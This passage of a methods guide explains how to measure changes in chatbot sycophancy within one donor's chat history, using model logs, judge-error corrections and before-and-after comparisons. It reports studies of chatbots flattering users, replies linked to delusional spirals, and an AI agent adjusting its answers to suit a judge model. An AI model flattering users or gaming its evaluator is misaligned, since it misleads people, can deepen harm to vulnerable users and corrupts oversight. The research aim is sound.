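The researchers ran only the October tests. The August results came from SpiralBench, a benchmark by Samuel Paech, a co-author of the study, and the team kept only the 14 openings used in both sets. Different testers or settings could therefore explain some of the reversal. But GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, and they would probably have moved too if the simulated user or the judge had changed. A difference that affected only GPT-5, such as a setting that one team used for that model alone, remains possible.

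The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The same version of GPT-5 judged both sets, but research assistants also scored the October conversations, and their scores averaged 5.05 per turn for good behaviour and 1.95 for bad, a ratio of about 2.6 to one, far below ten to one. Each date also had only 14 conversations. Because the simulated user responds to what the chatbot has just written, a small difference in the early replies could have grown over 20 turns.

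OpenAI's update of 3 October is a plausible cause. The company had trained GPT-5 Instant to calm tense conversations and point people to help, and the judge counted both as good behaviour. OpenAI's model notes list no other update to GPT-5 Instant between its August launch and that day. But Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to early October, so they may have run some of them before the update reached the API. In that case, an unannounced change would be more likely. Either way, a change by the provider seems more likely than a difference in testing, mainly because GPT-4o's results held steady.

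The reversal may not have appeared in anyone's personal history. People use ChatGPT through its app or website, and Kirgis and colleagues found that in October, GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. They did not test the chat interface in August, so their study doesn't show how much ChatGPT itself changed.

### How researchers lose the model information

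Chat data may lack a model label. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages shared by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers could not determine which model nine of the 19 had used. They report that 81.0% of chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5, so either those nine people had few of the chats or the percentages leave them out. The researchers considered their data too limited to draw conclusions about how the two models differed.

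Some of these histories came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation that removed identifying details before passing them on, and others came through an upload form. A conversation copied from the screen may contain every word and still lack a model label, so researchers should ask for the original export file.

Researchers can also drop the model label themselves. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected full account exports from 36 undergraduates, containing 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Their description of the cleaned file lists a user number, the conversation's title and identifier, a time, the student's text and the reply, but no field for the model.

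This omission matters for the study's main result. Ammari and colleagues found that apologies from ChatGPT in one week were the strongest predictor of heavier use in the next. They suggest that students value seeing a mistake acknowledged and repaired. But GPT-4 arrived in March 2023, partway through the study period, and at first only paying users could choose it in ChatGPT. If GPT-4 apologised more often than GPT-3.5, and the students who paid for it also used ChatGPT more, the same pattern could appear even if the apologies had no effect. A model field would let the researchers compare weeks in which students used the same model.

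The team kept no link between each history and the student who donated it, so it cannot find out which histories came from students with paid plans. This protects the students, but recording each student's plan at donation would not have weakened that protection much. An analyst can still use the remaining timestamps to mark changes that reached everyone on the same day.

### A model log for the invented donor

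Suppose that the donor kept the same plan all year, lived in one country and used only the ordinary chat mode with its default tone. Her log might look like this:

| Date | What changed | Evidence | Grade | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month two | Interface: new app layout | Release note announcing a gradual release | Staged | Model A |
| Probably month three | System prompt: new instructions about tone | Release note from month four that mentions a recent change but gives no day | Unknown | Model A |
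| First day of month seven | Weights: Model B replaces Model A | Release note, and a new label on the same day | Exact | Model A to Model B |
| First day of month nine | Personalisation: memory turned on | The donor's own note of the day | Exact | Model B |

Her label changed only once, but the log lists four changes. Three stretches have no listed change: months four to six (150 scored opportunities), months seven and eight (100), and months nine to twelve (200). Unlike a comparison of the two half-years, comparing months four to six with months seven and eight avoids both the system prompt change and the start of memory.

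For periods with no logged change, the analyst should write "no known change" rather than "no change". An unannounced change remains possible unless someone sent the same prompts through the same chat interface throughout the period, often enough to detect a shift of the size that matters, and the replies stayed steady. Without such a test, the analyst should not attribute a trend in that period to the donor merely because the log is empty.

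A provider may not disclose a change until weeks after making it. OpenAI, for example, took 25 days to list its cut in reasoning time. The analyst should therefore grade the final weeks of a history as unknown until rereading the release notes at least a month after the donor's last message.

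## Scoring replies so that months can be compared

A model log shows which dates to compare, but it doesn't record how often the chatbot agreed before and after them. To measure that, someone has to label hundreds of replies as agreeing or not, using the same rule for every month.

### Defining the behaviour and counting opportunities

For the invented donor, a reply might count as unreserved agreement if it endorses her opinion or plan and raises no doubt, condition or drawback. Before starting, scorers need to decide how to count borderline replies, such as one that calls a plan wonderful but mentions a risk in its last line. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests models for changes in traits such as accepting human oversight, and never counts a hedged answer as the desired one. The opposite rule could also work, but switching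 rules partway through would create an artificial trend.

Moore and colleagues wrote rules for 28 behaviours in their chat logs, with up to 12 examples of messages that did or did not fit each one. They compared their own labels with a judge model's in three rounds and revised the rules where the two disagreed. An analyst who copies this method should revise the rules using replies from every model period, then leave those replies out of later accuracy checks, because the revised rules will fit them unusually well.

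The agreement rate is the number of agreements divided by the number of scored opportunities. Dividing by all replies gives a misleading answer. Suppose the donor sends 200 messages in both March and October, and states an opinion or plan in 50 of the March messages and 100 of the October ones. If the chatbot agrees with 40% of these in both months, agreements rise from 10% of all replies to 20%, even though the chatbot is no more likely to agree when she states an opinion or plan.

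Whoever picks out the opportunities should see the conversation up to and including the donor's message, but not the reply to it. Otherwise an enthusiastic reply to "I might skip the party" could make a passing remark look like a plan, and the new model's style would affect the denominator as well as the count.

### Using one judge for every month

The same version of the judge, with the same instructions, should score every month's replies. A dated version name helps but does not guarantee consistency. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge an AI agent's answers, and the agent adjusted its approach to suit the verdicts. Habits learned on one kind of task carried over strongly to another in all eight runs in May 2026, but in none of the runs in June under the same model name.

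Liu blames a silent update. But the effect returned on 27 June, when Liu reached GPT-4o through a different service, so the service that relayed the earlier requests may have been at fault. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a less dramatic change, in which one of its measures halved between June and August while a closely related one stayed the same, although the model version and request format were fixed.

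An easy safeguard is to keep about 100 labelled replies and have the judge rescore them at the start and end of each session. If its labels change more than they do on an immediate repeat, the analyst should rescore the whole history. Shuffling replies from different months before scoring also helps, because if the judge changes during the run, shuffling spreads the extra errors about equally across months instead of concentrating them in the last ones.

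The analyst should also hide dates, model labels and mentions of a model's name from both the judge and the human labellers. People who know that a reply came from a supposedly warmer model may read agreement into it. The style of a reply may still reveal which model wrote it. Asking labellers afterwards to guess which period each reply came from would show how well the blinding worked.

Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge so that the donors' text would go only to OpenAI, which already had it. But GPT-4o had also written many of the replies, and Liu lists a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of judges. Running a downloadable model on the analyst's own computer keeps the text private and the weights fixed, though the model may make more mistakes.

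### How a constant judge can create drift

Even a judge that never changes can produce a false trend if the new model's style makes its replies harder to label correctly. The judge's errors are measured by its sensitivity (the share of real agreements it labels as agreement) and its false-positive rate (the share of other replies it wrongly labels as agreement).

Suppose each half of the year has 300 replies, of which 120 (40%) are real agreements and 180 contain some reservation. The judge catches 90% of the real agreements in both halves. It mistakes 10% of the old model's replies with reservations for agreement, because the reservations are plainly worded, and 20% of the new model's, because the reservations are surrounded by praise.

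| | Real agreements caught | Reserved replies misread | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 108 of 120 | 18 of 180 | 126 of 300 = 42% |
| New model | 108 of 120 | 36 of 180 | 144 of 300 = 48% |

The measured rate rises by 6 points although nothing happened to agreement. If the analyst knows the error rates, a formula recovers the true figure:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

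For the old model this gives (0.42 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40, and for the new one (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct disease rates measured with imperfect tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for judge models and notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing.

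Each model period needs its own error rates for the correction. If the analyst measured them only on the old model's replies and used them for both periods, the new model's corrected rate would be (0.48 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 47.5%. The false rise would grow from 6 points to 7.5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology exam questions. One judge model scored it 12.7 points below Qwen 2.5, because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33 points.

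This example shows that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on which model it is judging, but it is an extreme one. The judge did little better than chance on Gemma 3's answers, and spotting a reservation is probably easier than marking biology answers. Successive versions of one chatbot may also differ less than models from two companies.

If a judge's error rates stay constant, a before-and-after comparison will not show a change where there is none, but it will understate a real one. At a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a true rise of 15 points shows up as 12. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in such a comparison as long as they stay the same. They do not cancel in the worked example, because the same judge's error rates change with the replies.

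### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the error rates from replies that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty. Write m for the measured rate among n replies, r for the corrected rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate. If people have labelled a real agreements and b other replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

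[m(1 − m)/n + r²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/b] ÷ (s − f)²

Dividing by (s − f)² widens the interval when the judge is weak. Halving the gap between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate roughly doubles the interval's width.

The next table applies this to the worked example, where the true change is zero. "100 labels" means that people labelled 100 replies from each half, of which 40 were real agreements.

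| Method | Expected estimate of the change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | +6 points | ±8 |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 0 | ±11 |
| Corrected, with error rates from 100 labels | 0 | ±16 |
| The 100 human labels alone, without the judge | 0 | ±14 |
| The 100 human labels and the judge, combined by PPI++ | 0 | ±11 |
| Human labels for all 600 replies | 0 | ±8 |

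With so few labels, the corrected judge does worse than the human labels alone. PPI++, which Fiedler recommends, makes better use of both the judge and the labels. It starts from the agreement rate in the human labels, then adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rate on the unlabelled replies and the judge's rate on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate moves closer to the rate from the human labels alone.

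For one donor, labeling every reply by hand is simplest. At a minute each, 600 replies take ten hours. A judge model is more useful for pooled histories with tens of thousands of replies, where a few hundred human labels per model period can correct the judge's scores on the rest.

If the error rates in the worked example also applied to the donor's measured rates of 40% and 55%, the corrected rates would be 37.5% and 50%. The rise would be 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so it might be zero.

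A check on 100 labels per half could also easily miss the 10-point change in the example, because the margin on the change in the false-positive rate is about 13 points. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's error rates for each model but warns that finding no clear difference between them is not enough. On maths questions, the judge's performance did not clearly differ between the two models, but the shared correction still made them appear almost 9 points apart when they were practically level.

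These margins don't account for the similarity between replies in the same conversation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a method that does, in a study where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The method can be adapted to a chat history. Each repetition draws whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculates the measured rate, draws new error rates from the range that the labelled sample allows, and uses them to correct the measured rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected rates form the interval.

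### How well people and judges agree

All of this assumes the human labels are right. Researchers usually check them with kappa, a score for agreement between labellers that is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Study | What the labels describe | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | Topic, relationship, personal data and three other features | Kappa 0.71 to 0.97 | Accuracy 70% to 83% |
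| Moore and colleagues | 28 behaviours in chats linked to delusions | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.57, accuracy 78% |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Whether the user's task was completed | Kappa 0.25, same label 62% of the time | Kappa 0.29 with one person and 0.12 with the other |

The low agreement in the Bing Copilot study came from the completion label, which sounds simple. Hicke and Tomlinson found that in many public chats the judge had labelled "incomplete", the user had no concrete task and had typed only something like "Hi", so they treat the label as a sign of how concrete the task was. They also estimate that their two annotators would accept 72% and 81% of the judge's labels in the full data, where rare labels make up a smaller share than in the test sample.

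If two people disagree about a label on 38% of conversations, no formula can fix it, because the judge's sensitivity depends on whose labels the analyst treats as correct. It is better to rewrite the label's definition, and Moore and colleagues' rounds of revision are a good model.

Accuracy also varies between behaviours within one study. Moore and colleagues reread every message their judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts (62%). An average over many behaviours is therefore a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on the one being studied.

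Rereading flagged messages can't reveal what the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on long conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, and the judge caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. When such a judge reports no cases, the true rate is still largely unknown. The sample that people check must therefore include replies the judge did not flag.

The check on the judge must also cover every model period. Karnam and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, on one random sample of 50 conversations from about three years of chats, and reported one accuracy figure per task. Those figures cannot show whether GPT-4o labeled replies from GPT-3.5 as accurately as its own.

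### The 2023 dispute over prime numbers

A well-known early study of model change had several of these problems. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. It found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", mostly without checking any divisors. On a test with only primes, accuracy is the rate of answering "prime", so the change in the default answer looked like a lost ability. On an even mix of primes and composites, a model that answers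 "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number, and one that does so 2.4% of the time would both score 50%.

The scoring of GPT-4's code had a similar problem. The share of programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version added formatting marks around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March. The scorer had not changed, but the new style caused it to make errors, as in the worked example.

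The disputed result was not the June version's only drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 count "happy numbers", a task with more than two possible answers, and accuracy with step-by-step prompts fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The June version often ignored the instruction to work step by step. This result also fits the essay's distinction between capability and behaviour, since a model may still be able to do something it no longer does when asked in the same way.

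An analyst scoring a personal history can repeat the prime-number mistake. A chatbot that has started agreeing with everything will seem to have become worse at judging plans if the analyst scores only its replies to the donor's shaky plans, and better if the analyst scores only its replies to her sound ones. To avoid this, the analyst can label each plan as sound or shaky without looking at the replies, then report the agreement rate for each group separately. Comparing the two rates over time shows whether the chatbot agrees more with both kinds of plan or has become worse at telling them apart.

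Later studies pay more attention to how much difference a method detects when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues had begun to measure this. In their study, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% or 7.0%. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this ordinary variation by running each prompt 20 or 30 times on each of two models.

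Kaplan compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then trains copies on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers to find the smallest change the method can detect. The method compares replies to the same question before and after a change. It reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points, and Kaplan reports that earlier studies of deployed models did not state a detection limit. A single score over all questions would have missed the change, because it affected only some traits.

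An analyst can adapt both checks to a history. If the analyst randomly splits the conversations from one model period into two groups, the groups should have similar agreement rates. Repeating the split many times shows how large a gap chance can produce. To test for style errors, the analyst can take 50 of the old model's replies that express reservations, rewrite them in the new model's style with every reservation kept, and mix them into the batch. If the judge labels more of the rewritten replies as agreement than of the originals, its error rate depends on style.

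## Measuring how the user changed

A change in what the donor asks can raise agreement by itself, so the analyst has to score her messages as consistently as the replies.

### What to count in the user's messages

| Measure | What to count | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic mix | Each topic's share of the scored opportunities | Moving one topic to another app |
| Length and wording | Words she typed herself, greetings, direct orders | Switching from typing to dictation |
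| Opinions stated first | Share of requests for advice in which she gives her own view before asking | Longer messages, which leave more room for opinions |
| Personal disclosure | Share of messages that reveal something private about her | A divorce or an illness |
| Requests for sources | Share of factual questions in which she asks for evidence | Links that the chatbot now adds unasked |
| Challenges | Share of replies that she disputes | Fewer mistakes in the replies |
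| Decisions handed over | Share of choices that she asks the chatbot to make for her | Lower stakes |

The topics need to be narrow enough to capture differences that affect the behaviour under study. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. "Practical guidance" could cover both a plan for a vegetable bed and a plan to confront a sister, and a chatbot may agree with the two kinds of plan at very different rates.

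A change in prompt length is hard to interpret. A donor whose messages double in length may be pasting in longer articles, which need not affect agreement, or arguing her own case at greater length, which might. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) split 211,414 requests into the task, the background the user supplied, any role given to the chatbot, and the remaining wording, such as "could you please". The requests came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Long-term users mostly began with bare tasks, but by their twentieth request they were adding more background.

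The first message of a conversation is the least confounded measure of the user, because no reply in that conversation has influenced it. But it can't show whether the user challenges the replies that follow, and she may disclose more as the conversation goes on, so it makes sense to report first messages and later ones separately.

Challenges need a narrow definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies 26.51% of user messages in WildChat as "re-attempts with feedback". That category is probably much broader than challenges, since a user who asks for a shorter poem gives feedback without disputing anything.

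### Why four of these measures are only indirect signs of trust

A chat history contains only what the donor typed, so her trust in the chatbot has to be inferred from how much she discloses, how often she asks for sources or challenges answers, and which decisions she hands over. Any of these can be misleading. She may disclose more because she has nobody else to talk to that month. She may stop asking for sources because she now checks claims in a search engine, which would suggest less trust. A more accurate model gives her less to challenge even if she is as sceptical as before, and people sometimes let a chatbot choose a film because they don't care which one they watch.

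Some behaviour that looks like reliance is a test. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes a Reddit user who gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas to see whether it would object. In that user's history, the tests would look like sincere requests for approval. Another user challenged ChatGPT and lost trust in it because it gave way every time.

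Asking donors about trust is more direct, but they would have to remember how they felt many months ago. In the surveys described earlier, people recalled even their own prompts poorly. Researchers who recruit donors in advance can ask a short question about trust every month and check which of the four counts changes with the answers. For a history that already exists, the analyst should report each count under its own name and not combine them into a "trust score".

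### How much Bing Copilot users changed

The Bing Copilot study by Hicke and Tomlinson covers 11,905 people who used the chatbot in English between April and September 2024. The researchers left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of those included were probably new users. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group with 50 or more, because a plain random sample would have contained few heavy users.

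They divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last. Average sentence length rose by 6% to 10% between those two parts, which is the rise in message complexity mentioned earlier. The share of completed tasks rose by 0% to 2%, and people used the chatbot for 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject.

A separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day showed how the whole user population changed. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Overall, the population changed about three times as much as individuals did.

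The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Heavy users wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work. Most of the difference was there before they had practised, so someone who compared the two groups at a single point in time might have mistaken it for an improvement in prompting that came from practice.

The threefold gap may exaggerate how little individuals changed. Someone who joined in August had at most two months to change, while the population trend covers six. And because each person's tenure advances with the calendar date, a change in the product could have offset part of the effect of what people learned. But both problems would have to be large for individual learning to explain most of the population's trend.

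### How new users create a trend that no individual shows

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in January, and each uses 20% of their messages to get personal advice. By June another 1,000 people have joined, and each uses 50% of their messages this way. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the share of personal advice rises from 20% to 35%, although nobody has changed. If the chatbot agrees with personal plans more often than with other plans, the overall agreement rate rises too.

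Hicke and Tomlinson checked for this by grouping people who were active on only one to four days according to when they started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in much the same way that the population changed over time. These people had almost no time to learn, so the trend must have come from who was joining or from something that affected everyone on a given date. Longer-term users changed only slightly, so the arrival of different people is the more likely explanation.

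A comparison of prompts from 2023 and 2025 has the same ambiguity. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, labelled 1,000 prompts from each year, taken from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The share that spelled out the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points, and polite wording became less common. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer from a short prompt. That may be true, but the sample does not follow the same people, so the 2025 prompts may come from people who always wrote that way.

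Chatterji and colleagues found that work's share of ChatGPT messages fell, mainly because usage changed within groups of users who had joined at the same time, rather than because newcomers used it differently. This is closer to evidence of individual change, though a group's average can also shift when some members stop using the chatbot.

The trend in one donor's history cannot come from new users joining, because the history covers only her. But a published population trend may come from newcomers, so it is poor evidence about her. With many donors, the analyst should calculate each person's change first and then average the changes, since monthly averages over everyone would also reflect donors joining and leaving.

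### Stable prompting habits in WildChat

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how individuals phrase their requests. They took the first messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users and removed the task from each message, so that a change of subject would not count as a change of wording. They converted the remaining text into numerical vectors and measured how far each new message was from the user's earlier ones.

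Most users settled on a few ways of asking within three to five conversations, but the number of kinds of task kept growing. The curves fitted to long-term users give about 14 kinds of task by the twentieth conversation, but only three or four kinds of wording. Users did not move towards a shared style, so a donor's own early months are a better baseline than the prompts of a typical experienced user.

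Early habits also lasted. People who used "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of this to the early conversations themselves, but polite people would say "please" early and late even if the early conversations had no effect. Their statistical model includes a separate baseline for each user, but they assume this baseline is unrelated to early use, which seems unlikely for politeness. Either explanation implies that users' wording is stable.

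Requests for emotional support differed most from a user's other requests, by nearly twice as much as randomly chosen conversations did. So a donor who brings more personal problems to the chatbot will probably also change her phrasing.

The other exception came when people switched models. For 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, wording differed more between their last few GPT-3.5 conversations and their first few GPT-4 conversations than among those last few GPT-3.5 conversations. Some of this difference may come from the time gap, because conversations on either side of the switch are also further apart. Comparing two neighbouring blocks of GPT-3.5 conversations would show how much the gap matters. If some difference remains after accounting for it, an analyst cannot assume that a user's habits stay steady across an update.

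Users may change how they write to a model that has stayed the same. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu and colleagues found that requests to an existing version of GPT-3.5 became less varied when a new version of GPT-4 arrived. This trend was across the whole community, so another possible explanation is that the people with the most varied prompts had switched to GPT-4.

WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled form of their IP address, so one person who moves between home and work can appear as two users, and people who share an office connection can appear as one. Neither error is likely to have produced the finding that wording settles quickly. Merging several people would make the wording look less stable, and splitting one person would make some apparent beginners look settled from the start. But splitting shortens long histories, which could hide slow changes over a year.

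Automated use is a more serious threat, because a program that sends the same template every day looks like a person with very firm habits. Hicke and Tomlinson found that repeated templates made up 39% of a later, larger release of WildChat. The most common templates mostly appeared after the period Zhu and colleagues studied, and their dataset leaves out consecutive conversations that are too similar. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Bing Copilot users, so their habits may not be typical.

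### Do users matter so little?

These studies make it less likely that a donor's sentence length or favourite phrases changed much. But an analyst still can't ignore the user, because agreement depends on features of a message that neither study measured.

A donor might go from asking "What are the risks of quitting my job?" to asking "I'm quitting my job on Friday, good call?" She would now be seeking approval instead of drawbacks, but measures of sentence length and topic would show no change, because both questions have eight words and are about quitting her job. The wording measure in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* might also miss a change in her opinions, because it leaves out the background that users supply, where many people give their side of a story.

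Finer measures sometimes show more change. For example, Cheng and colleagues found a growing share of requests for a verdict. A rise across a group of donors may not hold for each donor, but it suggests that people can change in ways that matter for sycophancy while their sentences stay about the same length.

Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. Suppose half of a group goes from asking for backing in 20% of messages to asking for it in 60%, and the other half does the reverse. The average stays at 40%, although everyone changed a great deal. An analyst with one donor therefore cannot use a small average change to rule out a large change in that donor.

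### Splitting the donor's rise by topic

Suppose that the invented donor's scored opportunities are all about either coding or personal advice. In the first half of the year 80% are about coding, and in the second half only 40% are. A method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 shows how much of the 15-point rise in agreement comes from this change in topics:

topic-mix effect = sum over topics of (change in share × average agreement rate)

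within-topic effect = sum over topics of (average share × change in agreement rate)

Each average is halfway between the first-half and second-half values.

| | Share of messages | Agreement rate | Topic-mix effect | Within-topic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% to 40% | 35% to 40% | −0.4 × 37.5 = −15 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Personal advice | 20% to 60% | 60% to 65% | 0.4 × 62.5 = 25 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
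| All messages | | 40% to 55% | 10 points | 5 points |

The change in topic mix accounts for 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 come from higher agreement within each topic, which could reflect the new model, memory, a change in how she phrased her plans, an improvement in the plans themselves, or some combination of these.

Averaging the topic mixes of the two halves affects the result when agreement changes by different amounts in different topics. If agreement had stayed at 35% in coding and risen from 60% to 70% in personal advice, the within-topic effect would be 2 points with the first-half topic mix and 6 with the second-half mix. Kitagawa's method, which uses the average of the two mixes, gives 4. All three figures are valid, but they measure the change under different topic mixes, so the analyst should say which one the calculation uses.

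The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the topics. Suppose personal advice consists of everyday choices, where the chatbot agrees half the time all year, and relationship decisions, where it agrees 75% of the time. If relationship decisions grow from 40% to 60% of her personal-advice messages, agreement in personal advice rises from 60% to 65%, even though the chatbot treats both kinds the same way as before. With three topics instead of two, the topic-mix effect is 12 points and the within-topic effect is 3.

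A topic label can also stand in for another difference between messages, such as phrasing. An earlier example used the same percentages for messages that state a plan and messages that ask for backing. If she asks for backing mainly in personal messages, the 10 points might come from her phrasing rather than the topic. The analyst can check this by comparing plain statements with requests for backing within each topic, if there are enough of both.

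She has too little data even for this simple split. If her replies were independent, the 95% margin would be about 4 points on the topic-mix effect and 9 on the within-topic effect. Her history is good evidence that the change in topics raised agreement, but the 5-point within-topic effect could easily be due to chance. Reducing the within-topic margin to 5 points would take about 1,750 scored opportunities, nearly three times as many as she has.

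The 10-point effect also does not prove that the donor changed independently of the provider. If the new model's warmth encouraged her to bring up personal matters, those points are part of the update's total effect, and adjusting the estimate to remove them would be misleading for the reasons given earlier.

### Users who notice flattery

Some users deliberately change their prompts because they think the chatbot flatters them. Noshin and colleagues searched a ChatGPT forum on Reddit for words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025. Using keyword counts, they estimate that 7.97% of these discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy. Because the posts were selected for that subject, the figure does not show how common such prompts are among ordinary users.

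These users tried several remedies, which would affect a history in different ways. Some saved an instruction telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning, which counts as personalisation. Others asked what they were overlooking. Some removed every hint of the answer they wanted. If that means leaving out their opinion or plan, the message is no longer a scored opportunity, so the measured agreement rate would cover only the messages in which they still gave a view.

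A user's countermeasures can also hide a change in the model, so a flat agreement rate doesn't prove that the provider changed nothing. Suppose another donor's old model would agree with 60% of plans she stated plainly and 20% of plans for which she asked for criticism, while the new model agrees with 70% and 30%. She used to state all her plans plainly, but she notices the flattery and starts asking for criticism of a quarter of them. Her overall agreement rate is now 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60%, the same as before, even though the new model is 10 points more agreeable with both kinds of message.

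Other reactions are harder to see in a chat history. One Reddit user learned to skip the compliments, which would leave no trace. Others moved to a competing chatbot, so their ChatGPT export would show only that they wrote less. Some stopped discussing personal matters with AI, which would look like an ordinary change in topics.

People who notice flattery do not all want less of it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46% expressed serious concerns. Some people who were isolated or recovering from trauma valued the affirmation and sought it out. A donor who remarks that the chatbot is "always so supportive" could therefore go on to ask it for more criticism or for more comfort.

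The analyst can search the history for the donor's first comment on the chatbot's tone and add its date to the model log, along with any custom instruction she saved. If her requests for criticism begin soon after that comment, the comment suggests why her prompts changed. If the comment came days after a model update, her new prompts may be a reaction to the update.

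## Comparing replies just before and after a known model change

A person's habits usually change over weeks, but a provider can replace a model overnight. If agreement jumps on the day of an update, the new model is a more likely cause than the user. One donor's history can be enough to detect such a jump if it is large.

### Fitting a line on each side of the date

Economists often compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who barely passed an exam and those who barely failed it. *Regression Discontinuity in Time* (Hausman and Rapson, 2018) discusses the case where the cutoff is a date. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) gives the example of a power plant that installs pollution filters. The analyst fits one line to the readings before the installation and another to those after it, then checks whether the second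 starts at a different level or has a different slope. Interrupted time series analysis also fits two lines this way, usually over a longer period.

For a donor's replies, the model is:

agreement = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × after + b₃ × t × after + error

Here t is the number of days since the update (negative before it), and "after" is 0 before the update and 1 from then on. b₁ is the slope before the update, b₂ is the jump at the update, and b₃ is the change in slope.

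Counting t from the update makes b₂ the size of the jump. *Beta Regression with Autoregressive Errors for Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026) prints the standard equation with time counted from the start of the study, and in that form b₂ alone is not the jump. Suppose agreement doesn't jump at month six, but its slope is 2 points a month lower from then on. The lines before and after the update meet at month six, but extending the second back to month zero puts it 12 points above the first, so the software would report a b₂ of 12 although there was no jump.

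The method assumes that without the update, the donor's behaviour would not have changed abruptly on that date. She can change gradually all year, as long as nothing else causes an abrupt change that day. Hicke and Tomlinson found mostly small changes within individual users, which makes this assumption plausible for writing habits, but a divorce or a new job could coincide with the update.

A short window makes the assumption easier to defend, but while a study of exams can include more students near the pass mark, researchers can't add more days near an update. Hausman and Rapson note that many studies of this kind therefore rely on data far from the date of the change. For the invented donor, a window with 75 scored opportunities on each side extends about six and a half weeks before and after the update and contains no other logged change.

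### Other things that change around an update

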